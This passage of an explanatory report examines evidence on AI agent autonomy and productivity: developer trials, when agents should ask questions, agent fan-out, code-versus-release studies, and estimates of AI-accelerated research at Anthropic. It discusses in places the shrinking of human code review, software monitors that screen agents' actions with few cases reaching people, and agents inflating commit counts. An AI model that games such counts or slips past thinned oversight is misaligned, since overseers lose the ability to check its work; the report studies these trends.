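In August 2025, METR started a second experiment with newer tools. It recruited 57 developers, 10 of them from the first trial, and collected data on more than 800 tasks. With AI, tasks took the returning developers 18% less time (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more) and the new ones 4% less time (from 15% less to 9% more). In its February update, METR (2026) nevertheless called the data an unreliable guide to how much AI now affects productivity.

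The main problem was that many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part because they would have had to do half their tasks without it. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take him 20 by hand. Such tasks are missing from the data, so the measured time saving is probably too small. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made developers choosier.

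The tasks that developers did submit also caused problems. Some developers were less likely to finish tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none of those tasks. Others ran several agents at once, or did unrelated work while an agent was busy, and found it hard to say how long a task had taken. An experiment that measures hours per task works best when people do one thing at a time, but people who use asynchronous agents don't have to work that way.

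METR thinks developers probably gain more from AI than they did in early 2025. The raw results suggest this, participants said the same in interviews, and the missing tasks and developers probably make the measured gain too small. METR doesn't estimate the size of the increase, and it is cautious about the very large gains some developers report because developers' estimates were so wrong in the first trial. Use of agents such as Claude Code grew over the same period, but the models also became more capable, so the change can't be attributed to autonomy alone.

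### When an agent should ask

An agent's questions take up the user's time, but they can also save it by preventing a failure. An agent should ask if

*chance of misunderstanding × cost of redoing the work > cost of interrupting the user*

Suppose a user asks for a report on last year's sales, and the agent can't tell whether they mean the calendar year or the company's financial year. It thinks the calendar year is more likely but sees a 30% chance that this is wrong. A wrong guess would take up 40 minutes of the user's time, because they'd have to notice the mistake, explain it and check a second report. Guessing would therefore waste 12 minutes on average, so it is well worth asking a question that takes 3 minutes of the user's attention.

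The agent also doesn't know whether the user would prefer blue or green charts. The chance of guessing wrong is 50%, but changing the colour takes only 2 minutes. The expected loss is 1 minute, so the agent should pick a colour and carry on. It should still ask only about the year, even though it is less sure about the colour.

The rule assumes that the user's answer will settle the matter. Asking is worth less if the user is as likely to misunderstand the question as the agent is to misunderstand the request. The agent also has to estimate the chance that it has misunderstood, and it will put that chance near zero if it has misread the request without realising it.

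The idea is much older than language models. Horvitz's 1999 paper *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* applied it to LookOut, a program he developed at Microsoft to help people schedule meetings. When a user opened an email, LookOut estimated the probability that they wanted to arrange an appointment. It then did nothing, asked whether they wanted help, or filled in a calendar entry for them to review.

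Horvitz based the choice on expected utility, which is the value of each possible outcome weighted by its probability. Leaving questions aside for a moment, the program should act if the probability that the user wants help is above

*p\* = harm of unwanted help / (harm of unwanted help + benefit of wanted help)*

If unwanted help does as much harm as wanted help does good, the threshold is 50%. If it does three times as much harm, the threshold is 75%.

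The option of asking creates two thresholds. Suppose the right choice between acting and doing nothing scores 1, the wrong one scores 0, and asking always scores 0.8 because it gets the right result but takes a little of the user's attention. The program should then do nothing if the probability that the user wants the action is below 20%, ask if it is between 20% and 80%, and act if it is higher. At 80%, acting has a 20% chance of losing 1 point, so its expected loss equals the 0.2 points lost by asking, as in the rule above.

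The thresholds depend on the user's situation. If the user is busy and a question is twice as disruptive, the program should ask only between 40% and 60%. Horvitz also points out that unwanted help is more annoying when someone is concentrating on something else, which raises the threshold for acting. Someone in a hurry loses more if help doesn't come, which lowers the threshold. LookOut waited longer before offering help with a long email, because users needed more time to read it.

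If LookOut couldn't work out the exact time of a meeting, it could also open the calendar at the right week and leave the rest to the user, instead of guessing or asking. Similarly, a modern agent could produce both versions of the sales report, if the user can easily discard one.

Unlike LookOut, a modern agent usually starts work after the user has asked for help, so it is mostly unsure what they want rather than whether they want anything. It may also work for hours on a wrong assumption, and redoing that work can take much longer than closing an unwanted calendar window.

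### Whether agents ask well

Harder tasks are usually easier to misunderstand and take longer to redo, so an agent that follows the rule should ask more often on them. Anthropic found that Claude Code asks for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Anthropic takes this as a sign that the model has some sense of its own uncertainty, but cautions that it may be stopping at the wrong moments or asking needless questions. Product features such as Plan Mode could also affect how often it stops.

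Anthropic also used Claude to classify the reasons for stopping, so these figures depend on Claude's judgment. In 35% of cases, Claude stopped to offer the user a choice between approaches, and in only 13% to clarify a vague or incomplete request. When users interrupted Claude, the most common reason (32%) was to supply missing technical context or corrections. Claude might have prevented some of these interruptions by asking first, but the data don't show how many.

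*Ambig-SWE* (2025) tests whether asking the user questions improves results, using programming problems from SWE-bench Verified with instructions made incomplete. When models interacted with a user to get the missing information, their performance improved by up to 74% compared with working from the incomplete instructions alone. However, the models had trouble telling incomplete instructions from complete ones, so they weren't good at knowing when to ask.

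The timing of a question also matters. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, measured how much a clarification helps at different points in a long task. Clarifying the goal lost almost all its value once the agent had done 10% of the work. By then, the chance that at least one of three attempts would succeed had fallen from 78% to the level without clarification. Information about the inputs, which might include which file to use, stayed useful until about halfway through. After the midpoint, asking any question gave worse results than never asking.

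This complicates the simple rule. A late answer can't prevent work that the agent has already done, and the agent may not manage to undo that work properly. A late question may therefore help less, even though a misunderstanding does more harm as the work goes on. In the example of the sales report, the agent should ask about the year before it collects any figures.

A user could avoid most questions by writing complete instructions at the start, but would spend more time instructing. The benchmark *SWE-INTERACT* (2026) simulates a user who instead starts with an incomplete request, reveals further requirements gradually and criticises the agent's work along the way. The strongest models solved only about half as many problems this way as when they received the same tasks in full at the start. Missing information was rarely the only reason. As feedback accumulated, the agents also introduced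 bugs, forgot earlier requirements and broke working code.

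## Scale: one person directing many agents

A person who hands a task to an asynchronous agent can start other agents while the first one runs. This might let one user get far more done, a benefit called scale, which comes last on Shavit and colleagues' list.

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) describes how developers work asynchronously with GitHub's coding agent. A developer assigns the agent a written task, such as fixing a bug. The agent starts up on a computer in the cloud, finds the relevant code, edits it, runs tests and submits its changes as a draft. The developer is then notified and can accept the draft or ask for revisions. Each agent works on its own copy of the code, so the developer can assign a second and third task before the first draft comes back.

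### How many agents one person can run

Research on controlling robots has a simple formula for this. Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005), in *Validating Human-Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments*, estimate "fan-out", the number of similar robots that one operator can manage, as

*fan-out = (time a robot can be left alone / attention it then needs) + 1*

Suppose a coding agent can work alone for 45 minutes and then needs a person to spend 5 minutes checking its work and giving it the next task. The fan-out is 45/5 + 1 = 10, because while the first agent works, the person can attend to nine others for 5 minutes each and return to the first just as it finishes.

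Five minutes is optimistic for many tasks. In the earlier sales spreadsheet example, the user spent 35 minutes on instructions, questions and checking. If the agent worked alone for 45 minutes on a job like that, the fan-out would be only 45/35 + 1, or about 2.3.

The formula also assumes that agents finish when the person is free to attend to them. If the times vary randomly, several agents will sometimes need attention at once, and at other times none will. Under the usual simple assumption in queueing theory (exponentially distributed times), each of the ten agents would wait about 10 minutes per task for the person, who would finish about 10 tasks an hour instead of 12. Switching between tasks adds to the attention each one needs. If the person takes 3 extra minutes to remember what an agent was doing, the fan-out falls from 10 to 6.6.

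A high fan-out, the number of agents one person can direct at once, doesn't necessarily mean high output. Someone who gives each task 5 minutes can finish at most 12 tasks an hour, however many agents they run. If the agents took 95 minutes per task instead of 45, the fan-out would double from 10 to 20, but the person would still finish only 12 tasks an hour. To get more done, they need agents that take on larger tasks or need less attention for each one. Longer unattended runs help only if checking time grows more slowly than the amount of work done.

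### More code than releases

If human attention limits what people get from agents, agents should increase the amount of code more than the amount of finished software. Demirer and colleagues tested this with data on more than 100,000 developers from 2022 to 2026. (Demirer also co-wrote the paper on chains of AI steps.) They combined public records from GitHub, the main platform for hosting software projects, with Microsoft's confidential data on the use of its AI tools.

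GitHub's records cover several stages of production. A developer writes lines of code in files and saves related changes as a commit. They then submit one or more commits as a pull request so that other people can review the changes and add them to the project. Eventually someone packages the project as a release, a numbered version that people can install.

The study compares three generations of tools: autocomplete, which suggests code as the developer types, synchronous agents and asynchronous agents.

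Developers chose when to adopt these tools, and people often try a new tool when they are about to do a lot of work, so comparing their output before and after adoption would exaggerate the effect. Demirer and colleagues therefore used a matched event study. They paired each adopter with a developer who had been similarly active one year earlier, including on the matching date, and compared how the two developers' output changed over the next 30 weeks. The comparison group came from the previous year because developers who seem not to use AI now may be using it privately.

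Autocomplete raised the number of commits by about 40%. Adding synchronous agents brought the total increase to about 140%, and adding asynchronous agents brought it to about 180%. But the 180% increase in commits corresponded to only 50% more projects worked on and 30% more releases. The table shows what each generation of tools added, measured 21 to 30 weeks after adoption.

| Outcome | Autocomplete | Synchronous agents | Asynchronous agents |
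|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | 228% | 741% | 658% |
| Files changed | 51% | 187% | 52% |
| Commits | 36% | 109% | 34% |
| Pull requests | 11% | 65% | 72% |
| Projects worked on | 14% | 26% | 14% |
| Releases | 10% | 20% | Not estimated |

The 30% increase in releases excludes asynchronous agents, because they can't release software themselves. A fairer comparison excludes them from the commits too, which still leaves a large gap between 140% more commits and 30% more releases. The release figures also cover far fewer developers than the other figures, because most developers had no releases before adoption to compare with.

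The gains varied widely between developers. Asynchronous agents added 105% to the commits of the least active quarter, who had averaged 0.3 commits a week, but only 7% to those of the most active quarter, who had averaged 20. The headline averages count each developer equally. If one developer goes from 1 commit to 2 and another from 100 to 110, the average increase is 55%, though together they make only 11% more commits. The total amount of code therefore probably grew by much less than the headline averages.

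Demirer and colleagues also applied their method to two tools that don't use AI, to see whether it would find an effect where there should be little or none. The method found no lasting effect on commits from a paid GitHub subscription without AI. For Docker, a program for packaging software, it found a lasting effect of about 23%, some of which may be real. These results make it unlikely that the timing of adoption explains the much larger effect of synchronous agents, but they are weaker evidence against that explanation for the 34% that asynchronous agents added.

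It's also hard to tell how much of the increase came from less supervision, because developers who adopted an asynchronous agent also used synchronous agents about five times as much as before. The study separates the two kinds of agents' contributions by counting commits in agents' pull requests as asynchronous and all other commits as synchronous. If an asynchronous agent did work that the developer would otherwise have done, this method overstates its contribution and understates that of synchronous agents.

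### The weak link

Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking gains with a weak-link model. Each stage combines the previous stage's output with more effort, such as reviewing a pull request or deciding what belongs in a release. If AI speeds up only writing code, the slower human stages limit the final output.

How much they limit it depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. At zero, the inputs are useful only in fixed proportions, like bicycle frames and wheels. Above one, plenty of one input can largely make up for a lack of the other. The study's estimate for code and human effort is 0.25, close to fixed proportions.

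Suppose AI multiplies the output of one stage by A while human effort at the next stage stays the same. The output of the next stage then grows by the factor

*G = [θ × A^ρ + (1 − θ)]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ*

Here σ is the elasticity of substitution and θ is the weight of the earlier stage, so at the start, 1% more input from that stage gives θ% more output.

If a single stage gives code and human effort equal weight, θ is 0.5, and with σ at 0.25, ρ is −3. When AI produces ten times as much code, output grows by a factor of [0.5 × 0.001 + 0.5]^(−1/3), or about 1.26, an increase of only 26%.

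Most of that gain comes early. Twice as much code would give 21% more output, and unlimited code only 26%. But if people also doubled the effort they put into this stage, ten times the code would give about 2.5 times the output.

To estimate the elasticity, Demirer and colleagues used only the results for autocomplete, which helps with writing code but not with the later stages. The best-fitting values were 0.25 for σ and 0.75 for θ. Given autocomplete's 228% increase in lines of code, the formula predicts increases of 54%, 30%, 19%, 13% and 9% at the next five stages. The measured increases were 51%, 36%, 11%, 14% and 10%.

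The fit is good, but it uses two adjustable numbers to match five results and assumes that every stage works the same way. It also depends heavily on the steep drop from lines of code to files. If AI writes longer code to do the same job, human bottlenecks don't explain all of that drop. Demirer and colleagues reply that the gains shrink at later stages too, where wordiness shouldn't matter, and that developers accept or reject each autocomplete suggestion. These points support the general pattern more than the exact elasticity.

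The model also predicts poorly if it treats agents as a more powerful autocomplete, with predicted increases in files, commits and pull requests for synchronous agents that are about two-thirds too small. A possible explanation is that agents also help at later stages. For example, asynchronous agents prepare whole pull requests, and they increased pull requests more than commits. As AI takes over more stages, the gap between code and releases may narrow.

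Companies can also move people to the slow stages. In *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, Eastwood reports that Demirer recommends smaller teams, with more resources for merging, releasing and maintaining software.

### More apps, but not more use

Demirer and colleagues also looked at new releases on app marketplaces, though released software may go unused. Apple's App Store had between 30,000 and 50,000 new releases a month before a sharp increase in 2025, and about 100,000 in April 2026. New extensions for the Chrome browser rose from about 5,000 a month in 2023 to 13,000 by mid-2026. The number of new Android apps stopped declining and recovered modestly, while releases on SourceForge, an older site for desktop software, did not accelerate.

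The researchers then added up how much use each month's new apps got in their first three months. Total use didn't rise in the Apple, Android or Chrome stores, the three for which they had usage data. Meanwhile, the share of new Apple apps with fewer than 10 ratings rose from about 79% to 86%.

Many of the extra apps may not be very good. People may also have limited time to try new apps, so each app gets less attention when there are more of them. The data are consistent with both explanations. Ratings and downloads are also rough measures of value, and a useful app may take more than three months to reach its users. The results don't cover software that companies build for their own use.

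### What happened to review at one company

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests (sets of changes accepted into a project) per engineer within a year.

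By April 2026, active developers were submitting an average of 44.3 pull requests a month, 2.09 times the early-2025 figure of 21.2. Not all of this increase came from AI. He et al. compared the change in developers' output after they started using AI with the change over the same months among colleagues whose AI use hadn't changed. Their main estimate is that AI raised output to 1.46 times its earlier level. The size of the effect is uncertain because developers chose when to adopt AI and how much to use it, and some of the other methods gave much smaller estimates.

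The median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61, and the number of new features and bug fixes increased, so the developers don't seem to have met the target just by splitting their work into smaller pull requests. The gain was 44% in newer projects and 12% in those from before 2022, though the 12% estimate could have been due to chance. This fits METR's finding that AI slowed experienced developers on large, established projects.

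Reviewing this code was harder. The company's total number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its earlier level while the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The share of pull requests that a human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that got a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. AI reviewers filled much of the gap, and their coverage rose from about 19% to 84%.

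In terms of fan-out, the company raised output partly by spending less human attention on each piece of work. Whether this was worthwhile depends on what problems closer review would have caught. The share of pull requests that were merged fell slightly, from 91% to 85%, and the share that undid earlier changes stayed flat or fell a little. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. But the merge rate is a weaker measure of quality when review is less strict, and developers undo a change only after someone notices a problem.

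Between July 2025 and April 2026, the company's monthly spending on Claude Code rose from $42 to $856 per developer, while pull requests per developer rose to about 1.7 times their earlier level, so spending per pull request rose more than tenfold. The company put no limit on AI spending and had many new projects, so He and colleagues think its results are closer to an upper bound than to what a typical company could expect.

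People who produce a lot of code may commonly get less human review. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined projects from 224 organisations that do AI research and development. Among contributors it calls "fleet operators", the share of pull requests that another person formally reviewed fell from about 50% in early 2024 to less than 30%. The rate for all pull requests without signs of AI stayed at about 80%. Fleet operators already got less review before coding agents spread, so agents can explain at most part of the difference.

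### Speed and code quality in open-source projects

Code can work well today and still be hard to change later. In *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (2026), Agarwal, He and Vasilescu, three of the researchers behind the company study, looked for this problem in open-source projects. They compared projects before and after their first pull request from an agent, and used similar projects that hadn't adopted an agent as controls.

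Agents sped up work mainly in projects with no sign of earlier AI use. In 401 such projects, commits rose by 36% and lines added by 77%. In 117 projects whose developers had already used AI-assisted code editors, commits rose by only 3% and lines added fell by 6%, and neither change was statistically significant. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that the second group had already made the easy gains. These projects were also larger and more popular, which probably made it harder to coordinate and review extra changes.

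The code became more complex in both groups. A measure of how hard it is to follow rose by 35% in the projects new to AI and 43% in the others. Automated warnings about possible faults rose by 18% and 19% respectively, though the 19% rise could be due to chance.

The complexity results are worrying but not conclusive. In the projects with earlier AI use, complexity was already rising up to two months before the first pull request from an agent, so agents may not have caused all of the increase. That group also had only 73 comparison projects. Because the study identifies adoption from public traces, it can't measure how heavily each project used agents or how carefully people supervised them.

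These results are consistent with the stable figures at the company. Code that is hard to follow may work well for months, so nobody has a reason to undo it. The difficulty comes later, when a person or an agent has to change it. Someone who runs many agents at once may produce more of this code because they have less time to notice that a working solution is needlessly complicated.

### Why commits are a poor measure of value

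Commits are easy to count, but the count doesn't measure how useful the work is. One commit might fix a serious security hole and another might correct a comma. An agent that commits after every small edit can also have a higher count than a developer who improves a program by removing an unnecessary feature in a single commit. Pull request counts have similar problems, and they are even less reliable when a company makes them a target, though the checks at the company above found little sign of manipulation.

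Researchers haven't agreed on a better measure of productivity. In *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results*, Wittig, Mailach and Siegmund (2026) reviewed 45 papers on how AI coding assistants affect developers and found 187 different measures of productivity or related outcomes. A typical paper used about five. Even for the time to complete a task, some papers used direct measurements, while others used percentage estimates, ratings on a scale or comments from interviews. Readers can therefore often conclude only that two studies found effects in the same direction.

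Results were more often positive when they relied on developers' perceptions than on direct measurements. METR's trial shows how much the two can differ. Wittig and colleagues also found that only 15 of the 27 papers explicitly about productivity discussed other factors that might have affected their results, and nearly half of the 44 factors came from a single paper. If studies don't report how experienced the developers were or how complicated the tasks were, readers can't easily work out why the results differ.

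The studies of GitHub, of the company and of the open-source projects compare people or projects before and after adoption. They provide reasonable evidence that AI increases activity, but they don't show how much one person gains from running ten agents instead of two. A more useful study would randomly vary how many agents each person ran and how closely they supervised them, then measure the value of the finished work and the cost of maintaining it.

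### A bank, a software port and radiology

*One Developer Is All You Need* (Vilas Boas, Pinto and colleagues, 2026) describes a project at the Brazilian bank Itaú Unibanco, where three of the researchers work. One experienced engineer directing four agents built five features of a digital signature service in nine weeks. The bank had planned for a team of four to take twice as long.

One agent worked alone on routine parts, such as connections between systems, but the engineer reviewed each piece of generated code for business rules and anything customers would see. Undocumented behaviour in the bank's older systems caused rework most often, so the engineer's four years of experience there mattered a great deal.

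The time it took a piece of work to pass through the whole process settled at 15 to 20 days and didn't fall as the engineer got more done. Vilas Boas and colleagues attribute this to waiting for testing windows, accessibility approvals and handovers to other people. The project is a single case, and the engineer helped to collect the data. All 113 integration tests passed, but this is weak evidence because the agents wrote the tests as well as the code.

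Jarred Sumner's port of Bun, a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser, is a more extreme case. Porting means rewriting a program for another language or system. Agents ported 535,496 lines of code in 11 days with one engineer supervising. That is about 48,700 lines a day, or 100 a minute over an eight-hour day. Nobody can review code carefully at that speed, so the engineer must have relied mostly on something other than reading every line.

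Porting software is unusually well suited to one person directing many agents. The original program already defines what the new one should do, and developers can often reuse its tests. Most new products have no finished version to compare with, and someone has to decide what they should do. The number of lines of code is also a poor measure of value, because a port's immediate result is largely a program that users already had.

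Radiology, the example Shavit and colleagues use, has better evidence from patients. Sweden's MASAI trial of breast cancer screening included more than 100,000 women. In one group, AI assessed the risk in each mammogram. Most scans then went to one radiologist each, and those with the highest risk went to two. In the comparison group, two radiologists read every scan, as is usual in much of Europe.

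With AI, the radiologists did about 44% fewer readings. In the final results, published in *The Lancet* in 2026, 1.55 cancers per 1,000 women appeared between screenings with AI, compared with 1.76 without it. This met the trial's standard for showing that screening with AI was no worse. If reading were the only limit, the same radiologists could handle nearly 80% more mammograms. In practice, a clinic would also need enough scanners, appointments and staff for follow-up tests.

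Savings have been smaller for report writing. In a 2025 study at Northwestern Medicine in Chicago, radiologists who started from an AI draft spent about 15% less time documenting each X-ray. They still had to check the draft against the image.

Neither study tested the unsupervised system that Shavit and colleagues imagined. A radiologist still looked at every scan, and the AI saved time by reducing or assisting human work.

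## The impact multiplier: why autonomy may enlarge and hasten the effects of AI

In both radiology studies, the number of radiologists still limited how many patients AI could help. The impact-multiplier claim is about what might happen across science and the economy if AI systems no longer had to wait for people.

Shavit and colleagues state the claim briefly and leave much of the reasoning implicit. One possible argument starts from the fact that many of the expected effects of AI require action. A new drug needs experiments as well as hypotheses, and a company saves nothing from a better forecast until someone changes an order. If a system has to wait for a person before each action, human attention limits how much it can do. Companies can add computing power much faster than they can add human attention, so a system that acts without waiting lets the use of AI grow with computing power.

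Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform in August 2026. Anthropic analysed more than a billion agent decisions from that month. If a person spent ten seconds approving each one, the company would need more than 17,000 full-time staff to do it. Instead, software checks the agents' actions, and only about 50 of the highest-priority cases a week reach a human.

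The argument has two weak points. First, a system that needs human approval can also grow, because human attention limits it much less if one approval can cover a week of work instead of a single action. Second, attention is only one of the limits. More computing power doesn't make patients in a clinical trial recover faster, so a drug company with unlimited agents would still have to wait for the results.

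### Three readings of the claim

Shavit and colleagues' claim can be read in three ways, which need different evidence.

On the first reading, autonomy is part of what people mean by advanced AI. Besides OpenAI's charter, Shavit and colleagues cite Russell and Norvig's standard textbook, which puts agents at the centre of the field. Surveys of how people use the terms could support this reading, but economic data could not. The reading also proves little, because it makes autonomy necessary for the effects of artificial general intelligence by definition. A system that only gives advice would not count as artificial general intelligence, but it might still have most of the same effects.

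The second reading is that AI can't spread widely in practice unless it can act alone. Evidence for this would be a large effect that appears only once people no longer have to approve each step. A single large effect from a purely advisory tool would show that autonomy isn't always necessary, though it might still be for other effects.

The third reading, and the easiest to defend, is that autonomy scales up effects, including harms, that AI would partly have anyway. To test this, researchers would need to vary autonomy while keeping the model the same, then measure the total effect instead of the effect per task. If agents with twice the freedom did twice as many tasks but each task was worth half as much, autonomy would have doubled activity without increasing its total value.

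### A simple growth calculation

Economists have a simple approximation for how much a new technology raises productivity:

*productivity gain = share of tasks affected × average cost saving per task*

If AI affects tasks that make up 10% of the economy and makes them 20% cheaper, productivity rises by about 2%.

The economist Daron Acemoglu used this calculation in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024) to estimate AI's effect on the United States over ten years. He started from an estimate that AI could affect about 20% of tasks and assumed that companies would find it worthwhile to use AI for only 23% of those within the decade, or 4.6% of all tasks. He averaged the results of two studies to estimate that AI would save 27% of labour costs on those tasks. Labour makes up a little over half of the cost of these tasks, so the total saving was 14.4%. The gain was therefore 0.046 × 0.144,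 or about 0.66% over the whole decade.

Acemoglu's multiplication is right, but the inputs provide little evidence about agents. The figure of 23% came from a study of computer vision, where a company might have to build a system specially for one job. The savings figure came from studies of people who used AI to help them write documents or answer customers. In those studies a person still did the job, so his estimate is best read as a forecast for AI assistants of the kind available in 2023.

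More autonomy could raise both of Acemoglu's factors. It could raise the share of tasks because some jobs, such as checking thousands of old invoices for small errors, aren't worth giving to AI if a person has to follow every step. It could raise the saving because the person no longer spends time watching. If both factors doubled, the gain would be four times as large, or about 2.6%. Nobody has shown that autonomy would double either, but because the factors multiply, people who disagree modestly about them can disagree a lot about growth.

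Autonomy can also lower the saving if agents fail and people have to repair the work. In a January report on how people use Claude, Anthropic (2026) introduced measures of how much autonomy users give the model and how often it succeeds. The success rate fell as tasks got longer, so when Anthropic estimates how much of an occupation's work Claude can do, it weights each task by Claude's success rate on it. A similar correction would help here. If agents attempt 10% of tasks but succeed at 60% of those, the share that counts is closer to 6%, before subtracting the losses from the failures.

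The calculation doesn't include speed, which is a separate part of the multiplier claim. A 2.6% gain adds about 0.26% a year if it takes ten years and 0.52% if it takes five. Autonomy might therefore matter by bringing the gain sooner, even if it didn't make the gain larger.

#### Why human tasks cap the gain

Multiplying the two factors works only for small changes. For larger ones, it matters what happens to the tasks that AI doesn't do. Suppose a service needs all its tasks in fixed proportions. Its productivity then grows by the factor

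*1 / (1 − share of cost affected × saving)*

A firm that prepares planning applications might spend 60% of its budget on research and drafting, and the other 40% on meeting clients, visiting sites and negotiating with officials. If agents make the research and drafting 90% cheaper, the firm can handle about 2.2 times as many applications for the same money. If they do that work for free, it can handle 2.5 times as many. Better drafting can't raise this limit, because the whole budget is then spent on the human tasks.

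This is the same weak link as in the software data, but for a whole service. Autonomy would make the most difference in the work that humans still do. Giving the agent more freedom in drafting would add little, because drafting is already cheap. If agents could also take over half of the remaining human work at no cost, the limit would double from 2.5 to 5. But that work includes meetings and negotiations, which are often the parts of a job that clients and officials least want to leave to a machine.

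### Frequency, size and speed so far

If autonomy multiplies the effects of AI, those effects should be getting more frequent, larger and faster. The evidence is strongest for frequency. Claude Code alone accounts for 4.5% of all public commits on GitHub, or 2.6 million a week, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. eWeek's *Anthropic's AI Usage Study* reports that nearly eight in ten business interactions with Claude were automated. These interactions came through the interface that companies use to build Claude into their own software, so a high rate of automation is partly to be expected. The figure also covers only Anthropic's customers.

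Surveys of businesses in general suggest a slower spread. In the US Census Bureau's regular survey, the share of firms that said they had recently used AI to produce goods or services rose from 3.7% in autumn 2023 to 9.7% in August 2025. The bureau later widened the question to include any business function, so newer figures aren't comparable with these. A firm counts as a user whether one employee asks a chatbot for a slogan or hundreds of agents process its orders, so the survey can't show whether autonomy is responsible for the spread.

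Revenue is a better guide to how much customers value AI, though it measures their spending and not what they produce with AI. Todd calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025. In the part of 2026 he had data for, it grew at a rate that would multiply it by eight in a year. The time revenue takes to double therefore fell from about seven months at the 2024 rate to four at the 2026 rate.

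This apparent acceleration may come from Anthropic making up more of the total. Todd notes that OpenAI has been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold. As Anthropic's share grows, combined growth moves towards tenfold even if neither company speeds up.

An effect on final output is harder to find. In the software data, developers produced far more code but only somewhat more releases, and total use of new apps didn't rise. Agents have spread furthest in the software industry, so if autonomy had already multiplied output across the economy, we would expect to see it there first. It may be too early to see the effect, because useful software can take years to change how a business works.

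Scientific results that agents produced with little supervision would be especially good evidence. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes progress on CORE-Bench, where a model must reproduce a published paper's results using the code and data behind it. Models succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and reached the top of the benchmark fifteen months later. Reproducing a result is useful work, but the original researchers have already chosen the question, collected the data and shown that the method works.

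The AI Scientist, a level 5 system on Feng and colleagues' scale, is designed to produce new results. In 2025 its developer, Sakana AI, submitted three papers written by a newer version of the system to a workshop at a machine learning conference. Reviewers scored one of them high enough for acceptance. However, Sakana's staff had chosen which papers to submit, and workshops generally have lower standards than the main conference. The result shows that an agent can carry out a modest piece of research from start to finish, but one acceptable paper is little evidence of whether agents are speeding up science as a whole.

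### AI research as the strongest case

AI research is the most likely place for a multiplier, because if agents help a company build a better model, the company can use that model to do more research. The work also happens mostly on computers, and the company that builds the agents can decide for itself how much freedom to give them.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced an R&D Automation Index to track how much of this work Claude does. The index uses a scale from the research organisation Epoch AI that runs from level 0, where AI isn't involved, to level 5, where it works without a person. At level 3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At level 4, it "leads", completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

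The share of work at level 4 rose from less than 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. More than 90% of the work was at level 3 or above, and none was at level 5. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Anthropic based these figures on its own internal records, such as Slack messages, and describes the index as a prototype.

The index measures who does the work, so it can't show how much faster the work goes. If Claude leads a task that a researcher could have done equally quickly, the index rises but the pace stays the same. The amount of code doesn't directly measure speed either. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, argues that this implies coding agents alone more than doubled the total output of Anthropic's researchers. But he assumes that the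 new code is as good and as concise as the old, and he says others at METR disagree with his conclusion. The Next Web reports that human code review has become the bottleneck inside Anthropic, as it did at the software company that set a target for pull requests.

#### How much faster Anthropic is improving its models

Anthropic's own published estimates of the pace of its AI R&D had not confirmed a doubling. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the safety document for Claude Opus 5.5 put the pace at no less than 1.5 times the earlier rate. A later document for Haiku 5.5 put it at 1.7 times. In November 2026, METR published a higher figure in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent eleven weeks examining internal data and interviewing researchers at the company.

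METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, though it wouldn't be surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3. The main evidence is Anthropic's version of an index that combines scores from many benchmarks. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that scores had grown since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR's figure is higher than the 1.7 in the Haiku document because it includes unreleased models.

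The estimate depends on how METR does the analysis. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), other reasonable choices give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gives 1.4. Anthropic may have understated its earlier progress, which would make its recent progress look faster. Chan and Huamani's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* also reports METR's warning that the speed-up may be limited to tasks whose results a computer can grade.

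METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the current acceleration. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's guess that AI accounts for about 80% of it. If the pace has doubled, AI alone would have raised it to about 1.8 times its earlier level. In informal polls, staff estimated that the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR considered these polls very weak evidence, partly because speeding up one person's work doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount.

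Anthropic's staff told METR that the speed-up came mainly from AI assistance and not from fully autonomous work. The timing fits this, since METR measured faster progress from October 2025, but Claude still led less than 1% of the work in February 2026. METR thinks causes other than AI also played a large part in late 2025. The rise in that share to 26% may have helped since then, but the models became more capable over the same months, so the data don't isolate the effect of giving them more freedom.

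Readers also have to take much of this on trust. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information from the report, and METR says Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that this makes the work harder to check. In a reply quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said that publishing exactly what caused the speed-up could help other companies go faster.

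#### Whether the acceleration can sustain itself

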